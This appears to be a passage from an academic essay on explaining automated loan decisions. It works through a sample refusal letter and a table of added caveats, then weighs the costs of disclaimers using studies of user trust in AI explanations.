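> We refused your application because it scored 31, and we lend at 50 or above. The average applicant scores 52. Compared with the average applicant, your income lowered your score by 10 points and your late payments lowered it by 6. We also used four other factors, two of which lowered your score by 10 points in total and two of which raised it by 5 in total. These figures explain your current score. They do not show what would happen if your details changed, or what matters most for other people. We also ran your application with a higher income. At £34,000, with everything else the same, you would score 50 and we would approve the loan. If you changed jobs to earn that much, you would score 43, because a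 short time in a job lowers the score. When we checked the system against 1,000 past loans, it was wrong in 120 cases about whether the borrower would repay. We cannot check it this way for people we refused.

| Addition | Inference it blocks | Maxim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the average applicant | The lender deducts a fixed 10 points for her income | Manner | Argued |
| Four other factors, with increases and decreases | Nothing else counted | Quantity | Argued |
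| Figures do not show the effect of changes | The chart shows that any rise in income would help | Relation | Tested in a chatbot |
| Figures do not apply to other people | Income matters most for everyone | Relation | Tested in a chatbot |
| Result for an income of £34,000 | A small rise would be enough | Relation | Tested in a chatbot, together with disclosure |
| Result for a change of job | She can safely change anything the letter doesn't mention | Quantity | Argued |
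| Errors on past loans | The score proves that she would not repay | Quality | Argued |

The letter puts its most important point first, as Powell and colleagues did in their revisions. It also pairs its main disclosure with a second explanation, as the full chatbot did. But the trial tested this pairing in a conversation, and nobody has tested the letter as a whole.

Even a correction such as the error rate can have limits. The lender knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have, so the 12% error rate for past loans could be far too low or too high for someone like her. Without the last sentence, she would probably apply that figure to her own case.

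She may also draw new inferences from the new lines. She could read the sentence about £34,000 as a promise. If she comes back in a year with that income but one more late payment, or if the lender has replaced its model, she may be refused again. The words "with everything else the same" cover the late payment but not the new model. Another sentence could cover the new model, but it would make the letter even longer.

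### The cost of another caveat

Xuan and colleagues argue that listing every limit of an explanation is impractical, because there are many kinds of explanation and each leaves out different facts. They also doubt that readers would understand such a list or apply it correctly. Instead, they proposed pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps. The dashboard in the later interviews did this but did not reliably correct people's misunderstandings, so *Explanation Navigator* adds a disclosure about the user's particular question.

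Miller suggests that Relation can serve as a strategy for achieving Quantity, meaning that a designer can decide how much to include by asking what the reader wants to know. In the trial, 77.5% of the questions people asked the chatbots went beyond the chart they were looking at. Among these, the most common question about feature importance charts was what to change, and the most common about ICE curves was which inputs mattered most. A printed chart with space for one caveat should probably address the most common question for its type.

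Readers can also take a short list of caveats as complete. If the lender lists three limits in the letter, the applicant may assume there are no others, just as she assumed that the two bars were the only causes. The lender could add that the list is incomplete, but she still wouldn't know which conclusion to avoid.

A single caveat can also suggest something false. If the lender writes that the figures don't show what a higher income would do, the applicant may take this as a hint that a higher income wouldn't help. Suppose she starts out thinking there's a 50% chance that it would help, and that a lender would include the caveat in 90% of cases where it wouldn't and 30% of cases where it would. After reading the caveat, she lowers the chance to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. But if the program prints the caveat in every letter, her estimate should stay at 50%.

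The lender could prevent this by making it obvious that the caveat is standard. But standard warnings seem easy to ignore. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people gave paragraphs of AI advice an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5, and trust was generally high whatever the disclaimer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person trial of three measures, including a permanent disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not help people judge when to rely on the AI. Both studies concern trust in an AI's advice, and a specific caveat about a chart may work better than a general warning.

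More detail can lower trust without changing what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) gave 26 people an interface that showed the evidence for each claim in a language model's answers. They trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but did not rely on it significantly less. A lender that gave more careful explanations could therefore get lower ratings without helping people make better decisions.

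Answering questions one at a time avoids long lists and makes the reason for each caveat clear, but it works only if people ask. The trial required participants to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant. An applicant who is already sure that her income was the whole problem has no reason to ask any, so her letter has to include the line about the other four factors.
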